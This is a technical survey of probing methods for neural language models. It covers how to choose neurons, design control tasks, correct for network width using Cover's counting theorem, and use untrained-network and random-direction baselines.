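BERT needed more dimensions for syntax. It took 1,500 for CCG supertagging, which labels each word's grammatical role with one of 1,272 tags, and selectivity rose only from 7.3 to 15.1. Durrani and colleagues suggest that random dimensions may also do reasonably well on this task. When they kept 20% of BERT's dimensions and zeroed the rest without retraining, a random 20% scored 71.1% on CCG and the top 20% scored 75.1%. On parts of speech, the corresponding figures were 28.5% and 90.2%.

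The minimal counts are approximate because the search moves in steps of 1% of the model, which is about 100 dimensions in BERT and 31 in ELMo. The counts also depend on the stopping rule. With a threshold of about two points, parts of speech took 250 dimensions in BERT instead of 400, and CCG took 698 instead of 1,500. Durrani and colleagues note that all the models needed similar numbers of dimensions for most tasks, whatever their size. As a share of the model, however, the part-of-speech sets range from 4% in BERT to 12% in ELMo.

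They also considered choosing dimensions by selectivity instead of accuracy, but saw no simple way to do it. Removing a dimension can lower accuracy on both tasks equally, which leaves selectivity unchanged while the probe gets worse.

### Separating the ranking from the classifier

These studies judged a ranking by the accuracy of the same kind of probe that produced it. A high score could then mean that the ranking is good, that the classifier is good, or both. Antverg and Belinkov separated the two in multilingual BERT. They used nine languages, 13 grammatical properties such as tense and gender, and layers 2, 7 and 12, which gave 156 combinations of language, property and layer. They ranked the 768 dimensions in three ways:

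- The linear ranking orders dimensions by their average absolute weight in a linear probe.
- The Gaussian ranking is the order in which the Gaussian probe's greedy search adds dimensions.
- The "probeless" ranking uses the difference between class means, added up over all pairs of values.

Their linear ranking differs from that of Dalvi and colleagues, which gives each label an equal number of places. If ten dimensions matter for one label and only two for another, the older method gives each label five of the first ten places, so three useless dimensions rank above five useful ones. Dividing places equally could also inflate the minimal number of dimensions a task appears to need, particularly for a task with as many labels as CCG.

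Antverg and Belinkov then reversed each ranking and added a random one, for a total of seven. They paired every ranking with both a linear and a Gaussian classifier, and trained each pair on the top k dimensions for k up to 150. The results fell into three patterns:

- In almost half of the combinations, all three rankings beat the random one, which beat all the reversed ones, whichever classifier used them.
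- In some of the others, the Gaussian classifier did so well that, beyond a certain k, it beat the linear classifier with its own ranking even when the Gaussian classifier used random or reversed rankings.
- In the rest, the Gaussian classifier failed early, and the linear classifier beat it even with a random or reversed ranking.

A good classifier can make up for a bad ranking because information about grammar is spread redundantly over BERT's dimensions. Dozens of poorly ranked dimensions still contain much of it, and a flexible classifier extracts more from them than a simple one extracts from better dimensions. The flexible classifier may also memorise more. Most of the part-of-speech combinations followed the pattern in which the Gaussian classifier does better. Antverg and Belinkov point out that these combinations contain many function words, such as pronouns, for which memorising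 helps a lot. They had already removed labels with fewer than 100 word types to make memorising harder.

The selectivity results support this explanation. Beyond a certain number of dimensions, the linear classifier was more selective than the Gaussian one in all 156 combinations and with every ranking. The random ranking is the strongest evidence, because nobody chose its dimensions to suit either task, so the difference must come from the classifiers. The difference appears only as k grows, perhaps because the Gaussian classifier gains parameters much faster than the linear one. For each value of a property, the Gaussian classifier has 65 parameters on 10 dimensions and 11,475 on 150, while the linear one has 11 and 151.

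In the third pattern, few or no informative dimensions follow the normal distribution that the Gaussian classifier assumes, and the classifier was sometimes less accurate than always choosing the most common value.

Comparing rankings fairly requires using the same classifier for each. The linear classifier did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own on small sets, but worse on larger ones. The Gaussian ranking tests every dimension for first place, but its greedy search leaves more combinations untested as the set grows. It also misses informative dimensions that are not normally distributed. A weakness of the linear ranking, which Torroba Hennigen and colleagues had pointed out, is that weights depend on the scale of the activations as well as on their usefulness. A dimension whose values are ten times smaller needs a weight ten times larger to contribute equally.

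The smallest sufficient k therefore depends on the classifier as well as the selection method. Using the same ranking method and classifier for two networks only partly solves this problem, because the Gaussian classifier might suit one network's activations but not the other's.

### Whether sparse probes can memorise

Gurnee and colleagues argue that a sparse probe lacks the capacity to memorise patterns associated with a concept. If so, a control task would be largely unnecessary.

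The argument is sound for a few fixed neurons. If each word type always produces the same activations, a linear probe on five neurons can fit every possible yes-or-no labelling of at most six word types, and a corpus has thousands. The argument is less convincing for a few hundred neurons. In the study by Durrani and colleagues, control probes on about 400 selected dimensions were 58 to 65% accurate, far better than guessing among 44 tags. A few hundred common words make up roughly half of ordinary English text, so a probe that memorises only those words gets a high score. The search had selected these dimensions using the real labels, so they were not the best ones for the control task.

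Being able to choose the neuron also matters when k is 1. Suppose all word types are equally common, each neuron fires for a random half of them, and coin tosses decide the control labels. The table gives the expected control accuracy of one fixed neuron and of the best of 16,384 independent neurons.

| Word types | One fixed neuron | Best of 16,384 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 56% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 51% | 56.5% |

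With 1,000 word types, searching for the best neuron adds only a few points of accuracy, so a 1-sparse probe that scores 95% on a balanced real task is very unlikely to have done so by chance. An accuracy of 80% with only 50 word types would be very weak evidence that the neuron encodes the concept. Real neurons are correlated, which reduces the number of independent candidates, but they also take continuous values, so the probe can choose a threshold for each and has more ways to fit the labels by chance.

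Held-out data doesn't remove this advantage if the same words appear in training and testing, because a neuron that happens to match the words' random labels will match them in every sentence. With new test words, the expected score falls to chance, no matter how many neurons the search covered. The claim that sparse probes need no control is therefore safest when k is small, the data contain many different words, and the test words are new.

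Even with new test data, the null score can be high again if researchers use the test results to make a choice, such as which layer to report. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports probes that predict whether a model's answer to a medical question is correct. With shuffled labels, the average AUC over all layers was 0.488, close to chance. Taking the best layer for each of 16 combinations of model and writing style raised the average to 0.557, with a highest value of 0.622. The real labels gave 0.710 to 0.770, which is still higher than the shuffled labels gave, but by a smaller margin than a comparison with 0.5 suggests.

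### Controls in published studies

Durrani and colleagues measure neuron-level selectivity by reusing the neurons chosen for the real task on the control task. Antverg and Belinkov likewise report selectivity for given neuron rankings without describing a new search for the control labels. Repeating the search on the control labels would follow from the definitions of a control task and a selection method, but it is not an established way to measure the selectivity of sparse probes.

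Other studies keep the real labels and replace the selected neurons with random ones. This tests whether the choice of neurons matters, not whether the probe memorises. *NeuroActiSep* (2026), which uses MLP neurons to detect language models' factual errors, compares selected neurons with random ones from the same layers. On the question set TriviaQA, the selected neurons did better at every set size. In other tests, they had an advantage only up to 64 neurons in a Mistral model, and a weaker one up to 128 in a Llama model. In *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), a study of medical errors, the top neurons had almost no advantage. The AUC for BioMistral was 0.8084 with them and 0.8069 with as many random ones. A result like this means that the signal is widely available among the neurons, and that the selected ones are no better candidates for its location than others.

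Selection methods can also locate the same concept in different neurons. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) compares L1 regularisation with ranking neurons by their individual AUC. Only 5 to 19% of the neurons chosen by either method were chosen by both. Reused-set selectivity could therefore differ between methods even if the real scores were equal.

For its ranking of individual neurons, the same study uses a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false positive rate by the number of tests. At the study's overall rate of 0.001, a search through 16,384 neurons would require each neuron to pass at a significance level of about 0.00000006. The correction accounts for the number of single neurons tested without repeating the search, but not for the choice of sets of neurons. It also treats examples as independent, so it would not account for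 words that keep the same label throughout a dataset.

Recent studies of ordinary linear probes also differ in how much of the training procedure they repeat for the control. Mehrafarin and Konstas chose the regularisation strength for each real probe and reused it for the corresponding control probe. This saves time, but may leave the control probe poorly tuned and so make selectivity look higher. *Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, instead reruns the whole training procedure with random answers.

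*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) tests a full neuron search for a related problem, finding pairs of neurons in different models that respond to the same inputs. It shuffles the input positions for one model, which keeps each neuron's distribution of activations but breaks the link between the models, and then repeats the full search. The repeated search still finds roughly 20 to 100 pairs, with no systematic increase in larger models. The equivalent for a concept would be to rerun the neuron search on random labels at each width.

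## How network width adds to a probe's capacity

A control needs rerunning at each width because the same kind of probe can fit more meaningless labellings in a wider layer. A full linear probe has one weight per neuron and a constant, so it has 2,049 parameters in a layer of Pythia 70M and 16,385 in a layer of Pythia 6.9B. A k-sparse probe has k weights and a constant in both layers, but eight times as many neurons to choose from in the larger one. The full probe's extra weights can change control scores a great deal, while the sparse probe's wider choice of neurons changes them only slightly.

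### Cover's counting theorem

Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted the ways in which a flat boundary can split a set of points into two classes. The result became known as his function-counting theorem after he published it in a journal in 1965. For a linear probe with a constant on d neurons, it gives the number of yes-or-no labellings of N points that the probe can fit without error:

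C = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d)]

Here (N−1 choose i) is the number of ways to pick i items out of N − 1, which is zero if i is larger than N − 1. Since N points have 2ᴺ possible labellings, the formula has these consequences:

- If N is at most d + 1, the probe can fit every labelling.
- If N is 2(d + 1), it can fit exactly half of them.
- If d is large, the share falls from almost all to almost none within a narrow range around 2(d + 1). With 2,048 neurons, it is 94% for 4,000 points, 50% for 4,098 and 6% for 4,200.

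Cover therefore gave the capacity of a linear classifier as two points per adjustable weight.

With two neurons, a probe can fit all 8 labellings of three points, but only 14 of the 16 labellings of four. If the four points form a square, the two it cannot fit are XOR and its negation, which give opposite corners the same label and neighbouring corners different ones.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the formula by adding one point at a time. Take any labelling of the existing points that the probe can fit. If one of its possible boundaries passes exactly through the new point, a tiny shift puts the point on either side, so this labelling produces two new ones. Otherwise it produces one. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one weight, so the number of labellings that produce two equals the number that a probe with one weight fewer could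 fit. If C(N, m) is the count for a probe with m weights, including the constant, then:

C(N+1, m) = C(N, m) + C(N, m−1)

Applying this repeatedly until only one point is left gives the sum above.

The theorem assumes that the points are in general position. For a probe with a constant, this means that no flat surface of d − 1 dimensions contains more than d of them. With two neurons, for example, no three points may lie on a line. Points drawn at random from a continuous distribution meet this condition with probability 1. If the condition fails, the probe can fit fewer labellings.

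Pythia 70M computes the 2,048 neurons of an MLP layer from a residual stream of only 512 dimensions. Before the nonlinearity, all the vectors therefore lie in a flat 512-dimensional surface, which breaks the general-position assumption, and a probe there has the capacity of one with 513 weights. The nonlinearity bends that surface, so the activations can spread into all 2,048 dimensions. Cover's report shows that the count also applies to any fixed set of measurements of the original points, such as these activations, as long as the measurements are in general position.

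### Five thousand words at two widths

Suppose a control task gives each of 5,000 word types a random yes-or-no label, and each type always produces the same activation vector, so that each type is one point. The table applies Cover's formula to the MLP layers and residual streams of the two Pythia models, so all its figures are calculated rather than measured.

| Layer | Width | Fits every labelling of up to | Share of labellings of 5,000 types it can fit | Types a least-squares probe labels correctly |
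|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M, residual stream | 512 | 513 points | practically none | 63% |
| 70M, neurons | 2,048 | 2,049 points | 1 in 10³⁷ | 80% |
| 6.9B, residual stream | 4,096 | 4,097 points | practically all | 98% |
| 6.9B, neurons | 16,384 | 16,385 points | all | 100% |

The last column gives the expected accuracy, because a probe that cannot fit a labelling perfectly may still come close. The calculation assumes that activations are random and independent, and that the probe is fitted by least squares, which minimises the squared difference between the output and the label. If γ is the number of weights divided by the number of types, each type's own label contributes γ to the probe's output for that type, and the other types' labels add random noise with a variance of γ(1 − γ). The expected accuracy is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point √(γ/(1 − γ)) standard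 deviations above the mean. For 2,048 neurons, γ is 0.41, which gives 80%.

Suppose both networks encode the difference between nouns and verbs equally well, and a probe reaches 97% accuracy in each. Selectivity is 97 − 80 = 17 points in the narrow layer and 97 − 100 = −3 points in the wide one. A researcher might conclude that the larger model represents parts of speech less clearly, although only the probe's capacity has changed. Logistic regression without a penalty would fit more than 80% of the labels in the narrow layer, so the difference in selectivity would be smaller.

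Researchers often train probes on fewer examples than the activations have dimensions. For example, *Before the Choice* (2026) describes a probe trained on 2,625 examples, each with 5,376 dimensions. If those points are in general position, a linear probe could fit any yes-or-no labelling of them.

### Width and the score on the real task

Width can also change the real score. In *No Training Required*, Wieting and Kiela (2019) compared 300-dimensional sentence vectors, built directly from word vectors, with 4,096-dimensional ones, built after multiplying the word vectors by a random matrix. A logistic regression on the wider vectors was better at classifying questions by type (88.8% against 81.5%), but hardly better at judging the sentiment of film reviews (77.4% against 77.3%). The random matrix was not trained, and a linear map cannot by itself help a linear classifier, so the gain probably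 comes from the nonlinear steps that can follow the map, such as taking the maximum over words. Wieting and Kiela write that wider vectors have an unfair advantage because a classifier on them has more parameters.

Eger, Rücklé and Gurevych (2019), in *Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Sentence Embeddings*, report that scores rose as vectors got wider, but by less and less, both in three earlier studies and in their own tests with averaged word vectors. At equal size, some specialised sentence encoders had little or no advantage over these plain averages. They recommend comparing vectors of the same, or at least similar, size.

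When labelled examples are scarce, extra width can help or hurt. Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Representation Size*, derived exact errors for a linear regression trained on m dimensions and n labelled examples. The training error falls in a straight line as m grows and reaches zero at m = n. On new data, noise in the labels adds to the error in proportion to

min(m/n, 1) / |m/n − 1|

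This factor is largest when m is close to n. With 2,000 examples, it is about 42 for a layer of 2,048 neurons and 0.14 for one of 16,384. But if activations vary equally in all directions, 2,000 examples determine only about 12% of the wide probe's ideal weight vector, measured by squared length. The narrow layer might therefore score worse with 2,000 examples and better with 20,000, even though neither network has changed. These figures assume regression without a penalty. A well-chosen penalty greatly reduces the peak near m = n.

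### Choosing a few neurons from more candidates

A sparse probe on k fixed neurons has the same capacity at any width, so width matters only through the search. Suppose none of a layer's d neurons has any relation to the concept. Express each neuron's score in standard errors, the typical size of a chance result. The share of chance results above z standard errors is roughly e^(−z²/2). Among d independent neurons, about one will exceed z when d × e^(−z²/2) = 1, so the best neuron scores about

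z = √(2 ln d)

This gives 3.9 standard errors for 2,048 neurons and 4.4 for 16,384. The approximation is slightly high (the exact averages are about 3.4 and 4.0), but the difference between the widths is still about half a standard error.

The size of this effect depends on the number of word types. In the earlier example of neurons that each fire for a random half of the types, the best of 16,384 neurons got 56.5% of random labels right with 1,000 types and 78% with 50. The best of 2,048 would get about 55.7% and 75%. In both cases, choosing the best of 2,048 neurons raises the null score far more than widening the network to 16,384 does.

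For larger k, we can count the possible sets of neurons. There are about 2⁷³ ways to choose 8 neurons out of 2,048, which gives the probe about 73 bits of freedom, and about 2⁹⁷ ways to choose 8 out of 16,384, which gives it about 97 bits. Each doubling of the width adds about k bits.

The weights add more freedom. By Cover's formula, a probe on 8 fixed neurons can produce about 2⁸⁴ different labellings of 5,000 types. Together with the choice of neurons, that makes at most 157 bits at the smaller width and 181 at the larger, out of the 5,000 bits needed to specify an arbitrary labelling. *Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) uses an information argument that turns such totals into a limit on accuracy. For N random labels that are equally often yes and no, it gives

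1 − h(accuracy) ≤ bits / N

where h is the entropy, in bits, of a yes-or-no label with that probability. The best 8-sparse probe can therefore average no more than about 60.4% in the narrow layer and 61.2% in the wide one. An eightfold increase in width raises this limit by less than a percentage point, whereas it raised the accuracy of the full least-squares probe by 20 points.

Researchers often search over layers as well. Pythia 70M has 6 layers and Pythia 6.9B has 32, so the best meaningless neuron is the best of 12,288 in the smaller model and of 524,288 in the larger one. The approximation then gives 4.3 and 5.1 standard errors.

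To compare model sizes, Gurnee and colleagues took the highest held-out F1 over a model's layers for each concept. This biases the score upwards, more so in models with more layers. Suppose every layer has a true accuracy of 90% and there are 2,000 test examples, so the standard error is 0.67 percentage points. If the layers' errors were independent, the best of 6 layers would score 90.9% on average and the best of 32 would score 91.4%. The actual bias is probably smaller, because neighbouring layers tend to make the same mistakes. Choosing the layer on one set of examples and scoring it on another removes the bias, but averaging over concepts does not, since the bias is upward for each one.

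### What softens these counts

Correlations between real neurons reduce the number of independent candidates, but this lowers the best-of-d score only slightly because the score depends on the logarithm of that number. If a tenth of the neurons were independent at each width, the scores would be 3.3 and 3.8 instead of 3.9 and 4.4. The gap between the two scores would nearly disappear only if most of the wider layer's additional neurons duplicated others.

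Activations also vary much more in some directions than in others. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) combined the activations at three tokens into vectors of 10,752 numbers. The 128 principal components, the directions with the most variation, accounted for 52.7% of the variance. A layer's effective dimension can therefore be far below its width. But Cover's theorem doesn't depend on how much the points vary in each direction, so a probe with no limit on the size of its weights can still use directions in which they barely vary.

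Regularisation limits this by penalising the large weights that such directions require, but it does not remove the effect of width. With a very strong penalty on the squared weights, a least-squares probe's weights become proportional to the differences between the class means. For 5,000 types and independent, equally variable activations, the probe would then label about 74% of the types correctly at 2,048 neurons and 96% at 16,384. Without a penalty, the figures were 80% and 100%, so the gap between the two widths is slightly larger with the penalty.

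Adding new words to the training set makes memorising harder. With 50,000 distinct words instead of 5,000, the unpenalised least-squares probe would get 58% right in the narrow layer and 76% in the wide one. New sentences with familiar words add no new labels, but they also make memorising harder, because a word's activations change with its context and the probe must place all its occurrences on the same side of the boundary. Word frequency also narrows the gap between the two layers, because a probe on either one has enough weights to memorise the most common words.

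Control accuracy depends on more than width. In Durrani and colleagues' part-of-speech experiments, probes using all dimensions had a control accuracy of 76.7% for ELMo, with 3,072 dimensions, but 72.6% for XLNet, with 9,984. ELMo's narrower vectors were easier to memorise from, perhaps because words are easier to tell apart in them.

### Making the two widths comparable

Researchers can either give the probes equal capacity or measure the effect of capacity at each width. The table compares the main options.

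| Method | Full linear probe | Sparse probe | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same ratio of examples to width | equalises capacity | overcorrects | eight times as many distinct examples |
| Random projection to a common width | equalises capacity | unsuitable | weakens the signal more in the wider layer |
| Random sample of neurons | equalises capacity | equalises the search | often omits the neurons that matter |
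| Low-rank probe | reduces capacity, which still grows with width | no effect | no help for a yes-or-no concept |
| Equal selection pool | equalises capacity | equalises the search if labels play no part | may omit relevant neurons |
| Control task at every width | measures the effect | measures the effect | computing time |

Keeping the ratio of examples to width constant gives least-squares probes on the narrow and wide layers the same expected control accuracy and puts them at the same point on the error curve of Njaradi and colleagues. But a control task that uses 5,000 word types for the narrow layer would then need about 40,000 for the wide one, many of them rare. Using 5,000 types for the wide layer instead would leave 625 for the narrow one, which may be too few for its probe to learn the real task. In *Before the Choice*, one measure of a probe's sensitivity rose from 0.394 to 0.752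 as the training set grew from about 218 to 852 examples. Hewitt and Liang found that training on fewer sentences considerably reduced accuracy on dependency prediction.

A constant ratio is also wrong for sparse probes, because their null score depends only weakly on width but strongly on the number of types. The best meaningless neuron would score 55.7% in the narrow layer with 1,000 types and 52.3% in the wide layer with 8,000, so the wide layer would now have the lower null score.

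Random projection multiplies each activation vector by a random matrix to give it a chosen length. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), for example, reduces activations to 64 dimensions this way as a control. Each new dimension mixes all the original neurons, so a probe on the projected activations cannot show whether a concept is localised. Projection can also put the wider layer at a disadvantage. If the two classes are 4 standard deviations apart and the activations are equally noisy in every direction, a probe on all 16,384 neurons can reach 97.7% accuracy. Projecting to 2,048 dimensions divides the separation by √8, which lowers the best possible accuracy to 76%, while the narrow layer needs no projection. The loss is smaller if most of the noise lies in a few directions.

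Keeping the largest principal components usually preserves more. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) uses 64 of them to compare probes fairly. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), varying the number from 4 to 64 changed the best layer's accuracy by at most 5 points for any concept. Finding the components requires no labels, so this step adds no opportunity to match the labels by chance. However, a concept carried by one rarely active neuron may account for little variance and be lost.

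It is also hard to tell how much of such a loss is due to dimensionality. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) reverses the usual direction of probing by predicting a speech model's activations from features of the words. Reducing one group of features from 100 dimensions to 25 left about 57% of its measured contribution, and reducing it to 10 left 29%. The paper attributes much of the contribution to dimensionality, but the discarded components also contained information about the words, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of having fewer dimensions from the effect of losing that information.

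Sampling 2,048 of the wide layer's neurons at random keeps the neurons intact and equalises both the number of weights and the number of neurons to search. But each neuron has only a one-in-eight chance of being included, so if a single neuron carries the concept, seven out of eight samples will miss it. If five neurons each carry it in full, about half of the samples will include at least one. Averaging over samples therefore measures how widely available the concept is in the layer, and makes a highly localised concept look absent.

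Low-rank probes restrict how many directions in the activations a classifier can use. Hewitt and Liang limited a linear part-of-speech probe on ELMo to 10 directions, which reduced its weights from about 46,000 to 10,700 with almost no loss of accuracy. A 10-direction probe for the same task on 16,384 neurons would have about 164,000 weights, so its capacity would still grow with width. The method makes no difference for a yes-or-no concept, because an ordinary linear probe already uses only one direction. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) found that single directions distinguished reasoning from factual recall as well as a full 1,024-dimensional probe. This is evidence that the distinction lies along one direction, but finding that direction from labelled examples still means setting 1,024 weights.

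Other ways of limiting capacity can reduce accuracy. A stronger penalty on the weights raised the selectivity of Hewitt and Liang's hidden-layer probe for dependencies from −0.7 to 6.2 but lowered its accuracy from 92.3% to 90.5%. Pimentel and colleagues object that maximising selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, and that a simple probe's low score may mean only that the information is less accessible.

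An equal selection pool gives sparse probes the same number of candidate neurons at each width. Filtering every layer down to 1,024 neurons, as Gurnee and colleagues did, does not achieve this if the filter uses the labels, because the filter itself chooses from more neurons in a wider layer. Their filter keeps the neurons with the largest differences between class means, so it always keeps the neuron that best matches the labels by chance. If no neuron is related to the concept, the 1,024 neurons kept from a layer of 2,048 all have class means that differ by at least 0.7 standard errors, while for those kept from a layer of 16,384 the difference is at least 1.9.

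The researcher could correct this in two ways. One is to choose the pool without labels, for example by keeping the neurons whose activations vary most on ordinary text, though this may discard relevant neurons. The other is to filter on one set of words and choose the final neurons on another, so that a neuron that matches the first set by chance has no advantage on the second. This keeps relevant neurons in the pool but requires more labelled words.

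Researchers can rerun the control task at every width without changing the network or the real probe. *What are They Thinking?* (2026), for instance, trains probes on random labels for each of seven models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. To capture the effect of width on memorising, the control task must give each word type a fixed random label rather than shuffle labels among examples. The control probe also needs its own penalty at each width. Mehrafarin and Konstas reused the real probe's penalty, which might suit random labels better at one width than at another.

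For a sparse probe, the control must repeat the whole search, including the choice of layer. Running twenty random labellings over all 32 layers of Pythia 6.9B would take about three minutes per concept with the difference of means and more than nine hours with optimal sparse probing.

Li and colleagues showed, by randomising GPT-2's weights, that the resulting control scores depend on the network as well as on width. A further control could replace each word type's activations with a fixed random vector of the same width. Its score would depend only on the probe, the search and the data, so comparing it with the ordinary control score would show how much the network's own activations help the probe memorise words.

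## Baselines from untrained networks and random directions

Control tasks replace the labels and keep the network. A researcher can also keep the labels, replace part of the probe's input, and measure how far the score falls. The table lists three baselines of this kind.

| Baseline | What stays the same | What changes | What a higher real score suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | architecture, width, texts, labels, search | the weights | training made the concept easier to read |
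| Random directions | the trained activations | the axes the probe can choose from | the concept lines up with neurons |
| Random neurons | the trained activations and their axes | the choice of neurons | the search found better neurons than chance would |

Suppose a 5-sparse probe for past tense, which reads the five best neurons in a layer of Pythia 70M, has an F1 of 0.90. If five random neurons also reach 0.90, selecting the neurons didn't help, and the concept can be read from almost anywhere in the layer. If random neurons do badly but the five best directions of a randomly rotated layer reach 0.90, the concept is present in the layer but isn't aligned with individual neurons. If the five best neurons of an untrained Pythia 70M reach 0.90, the score is no evidence that training had any effect.

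### Why untrained networks score well

A network with random weights still gives each word a pattern of activations that almost certainly differs from every other word's, so a probe can learn the labels of words in its training data and predict them when those words reappear. In an untrained transformer, the residual stream also carries each token's embedding through the layers, because each layer only adds to it.

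Random nonlinear layers also let a linear probe read more functions of the input. In the XOR example, the concept is present when exactly one of the binary inputs x₁ and x₂ is 1, and no weighted sum of the two can detect it. But a neuron with the activation ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is active only when both inputs are 1, and subtracting twice that activation from x₁ + x₂ gives 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent. Random weights will rarely produce this neuron, but any ReLU neuron that is active for some of the four input combinations and inactive for others is a nonlinear function of x₁ and x₂, and a probe can combine several such neurons to detect the concept.

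More random neurons give the probe more functions to combine and, by Cover's function-counting theorem, let it fit more labellings. A probe's score on an untrained network therefore tends to rise with the network's width, so an untrained Pythia 70M cannot serve as the baseline for Pythia 6.9B.

### Untrained encoders and the amount of probe data

Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's spelling-based word vectors through a recurrent network with random weights and compared the output with ELMo's two trained layers. The table gives the accuracy (in per cent) and selectivity of the simplest probe for each task.

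| Layer | Parts of speech, accuracy | Parts of speech, selectivity | Dependencies, accuracy | Dependencies, selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 96.3 | 20.6 | 79.9 | −4.3 |
| Trained layer 1 | 97.2 | 26.0 | 89.7 | 6.7 |
| Trained layer 2 | 96.6 | 31.4 | 84.5 | 6.2 |

For parts of speech, layer 2 of the trained network is 0.3 points more accurate than the untrained network, and with a hidden-layer probe it is slightly less accurate (97.0% against 97.1%). They differ more on the control task, where the untrained network scores 75.7% and layer 2 scores 65.2%. This fits Hewitt and Liang's view that probes on layer 2 rely less on word identity. A word's dependencies vary from sentence to sentence, so recognising the word helps less, and training raises accuracy by 4.6 to 9.8 points.

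This baseline is only partly untrained, because it keeps ELMo's trained word vectors, which may already place nouns near other nouns. Comparing it with the fully trained model therefore measures only the effect of training the recurrent layers.

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, randomised the word vectors too. They probed two untrained recurrent networks with different random seeds, and similar networks trained on language modelling, translation and other tasks. They trained a probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units on all, a tenth or a hundredth of the labelled sentences. The table shows layer 1 accuracy in per cent for the untrained networks (averaged over the seeds) and for a language model trained on 63 million sentences. The memorising baseline assigns each word its most frequent tag.

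| Task | Probe data | Untrained | Trained | Memorised tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 100% | 93.8 | 96.7 | 89.9 |
| Parts of speech | 10% | 90.6 | 96.0 | 88.6 |
| Parts of speech | 1% | 74.5 | 94.8 | 81.8 |
| CCG supertags | 100% | 85.4 | 93.0 | 71.6 |
| CCG supertags | 10% | 77.0 | 90.1 | 68.3 |
| CCG supertags | 1% | 61.5 | 83.9 | 62.3 |

The gain from training grows from 3 points to 20 for parts of speech, and from 8 to 22 for CCG, although the networks are the same in every row. Zhang and Bowman suspected that a probe with plenty of data memorises combinations of neighbouring words and their tags. To test this, they trained probes to name a nearby word from a given word's activations. Probes on the untrained networks did better than probes on any trained one, which supports their explanation and suggests that training discards some detail about the surrounding words.

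Training a network can lower its probe score. With all the probe data, the untrained networks scored higher on parts of speech than every autoencoder (a network trained to reproduce its input sentence), but the best autoencoders scored higher when the probes had only 1% of the data.

In the trained networks, parts of speech were usually predicted more accurately from layer 1 than from layer 2. The untrained networks showed the same pattern (93.8% against 90.4%), so the difference may come from the architecture rather than from training.

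### Random encoders of growing width

Wieting and Kiela built sentence vectors with three kinds of random encoder. One multiplies word vectors by a random matrix, and the other two are random recurrent networks, which read the words in order. One of these networks, the echo state network, has weights scaled so that the influence of earlier words fades. At 4,096 dimensions, the trained encoder InferSent beat the best random encoder by an average of 1.7 points over ten tasks. SkipThought, another trained encoder, scored 0.4 points lower than the best random encoder. Its sentence vectors were larger, with 4,800 dimensions, but it used older word vectors.

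They then tested the random encoders at seven widths from 512 to 24,576 dimensions. Scores mostly rose with width, though on some tasks they began to fall at the largest widths, probably from overfitting. On classifying questions by type, the echo state network scored 87.9% at 4,096 dimensions, behind InferSent's 90.8%. At 24,576 dimensions it scored 92.2%, ahead of the 90.6% that InferSent scored after a random projection to that width. The wider comparison somewhat favours the random encoder, which gains some new functions as it widens, while a random linear projection adds none to InferSent's vector. A trained encoder of that width might have kept its lead.

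Wieting and Kiela recommend comparing a trained encoder with a random one of the same width, and their results show why the architecture should match too. When a probe had to detect whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, the trained encoder InferSent scored 57.3%. The random-matrix encoder, which ignores word order, scored 49.8%, no better than guessing. The echo state network, a random network that reads words in order, scored 62.9%. InferSent would seem to have gained 7.5 points from training if compared only with the random-matrix encoder, but it scored 5.6 points below the echo state network.

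### Random directions in a trained layer

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether neurons are better units than arbitrary directions, using compound words such as "social security" in the early layers of Pythia 1B. They multiplied the activations by each of five random d × d matrices, so that each new dimension mixed all the neurons. In the original basis and each random basis, they took the 100 dimensions with the largest difference in class means, trained a 1-sparse probe on each and compared the 50 best. The neurons had higher F1 scores than the random dimensions. Probes on several neurons also generally had a lower loss than probes on the same number of random dimensions.

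For all their concepts and models, they used a different baseline, a probe trained on the activations projected onto k random orthogonal directions. The k-sparse probe uses neurons selected from a large pool, but this baseline involves no selection. The difference between the two scores therefore combines the benefit of the neuron basis with the benefit of the search. Only the d × d version isolates the benefit of the basis, because it uses the same search on both sides.

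The random-basis score also depends on width. Suppose one neuron separates French from other texts by 4 standard deviations, all other neurons are equally noisy and unrelated to French, and half of the texts are French. A probe on that neuron is right 97.7% of the time. Each random direction contains only a small part of it:

- Among 2,048 random directions, the best one has a weight of about 0.08 on the French neuron. Its separation is 0.32 standard deviations, which gives an accuracy of 56%.
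- Among 16,384 random directions, the best weight is about 0.03, which gives an accuracy of 53%.

The neuron's advantage grows from 41 points to 45, although it detects French equally well in both layers.

If the same total separation were spread evenly over all 2,048 neurons, each neuron would carry only 0.02 of it. The best random direction would still carry 0.08, so it would beat every neuron. A negative result in this test can therefore mean that a concept is spread more evenly over the neurons than a random rotation would spread it.

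Real neurons also differ in variance, and those with the highest variance dominate every random mixture. Rescaling all neurons to the same variance before mixing them can change the baseline, so a comparison of two widths should rescale both layers or neither.

### Randomly chosen neurons

Random neurons did surprisingly well in Gurnee and colleagues' comparison of selection methods, and for some concepts a probe on a larger random set performs nearly as well as the best probe. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, the study of medical errors, probes on 500 random neurons came within 0.007 of the best probe's AUC in all four models. Selected neurons were clearly better than random ones only in sets of fewer than about 50, and the two performed equally well at around 300.

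The random sets also beat the full layer in every model, by 0.007 to 0.044. This probably reflects the probe more than the layer. Two of the models have 14,336 neurons in the probed layer, and each probe had about 17,000 training examples. This ratio of weights to examples is close to the one at which label noise most harms a regression without a penalty, though these probes did have a penalty. The other two models have 11,008 neurons, and their full-layer probes trailed the random sets by less.

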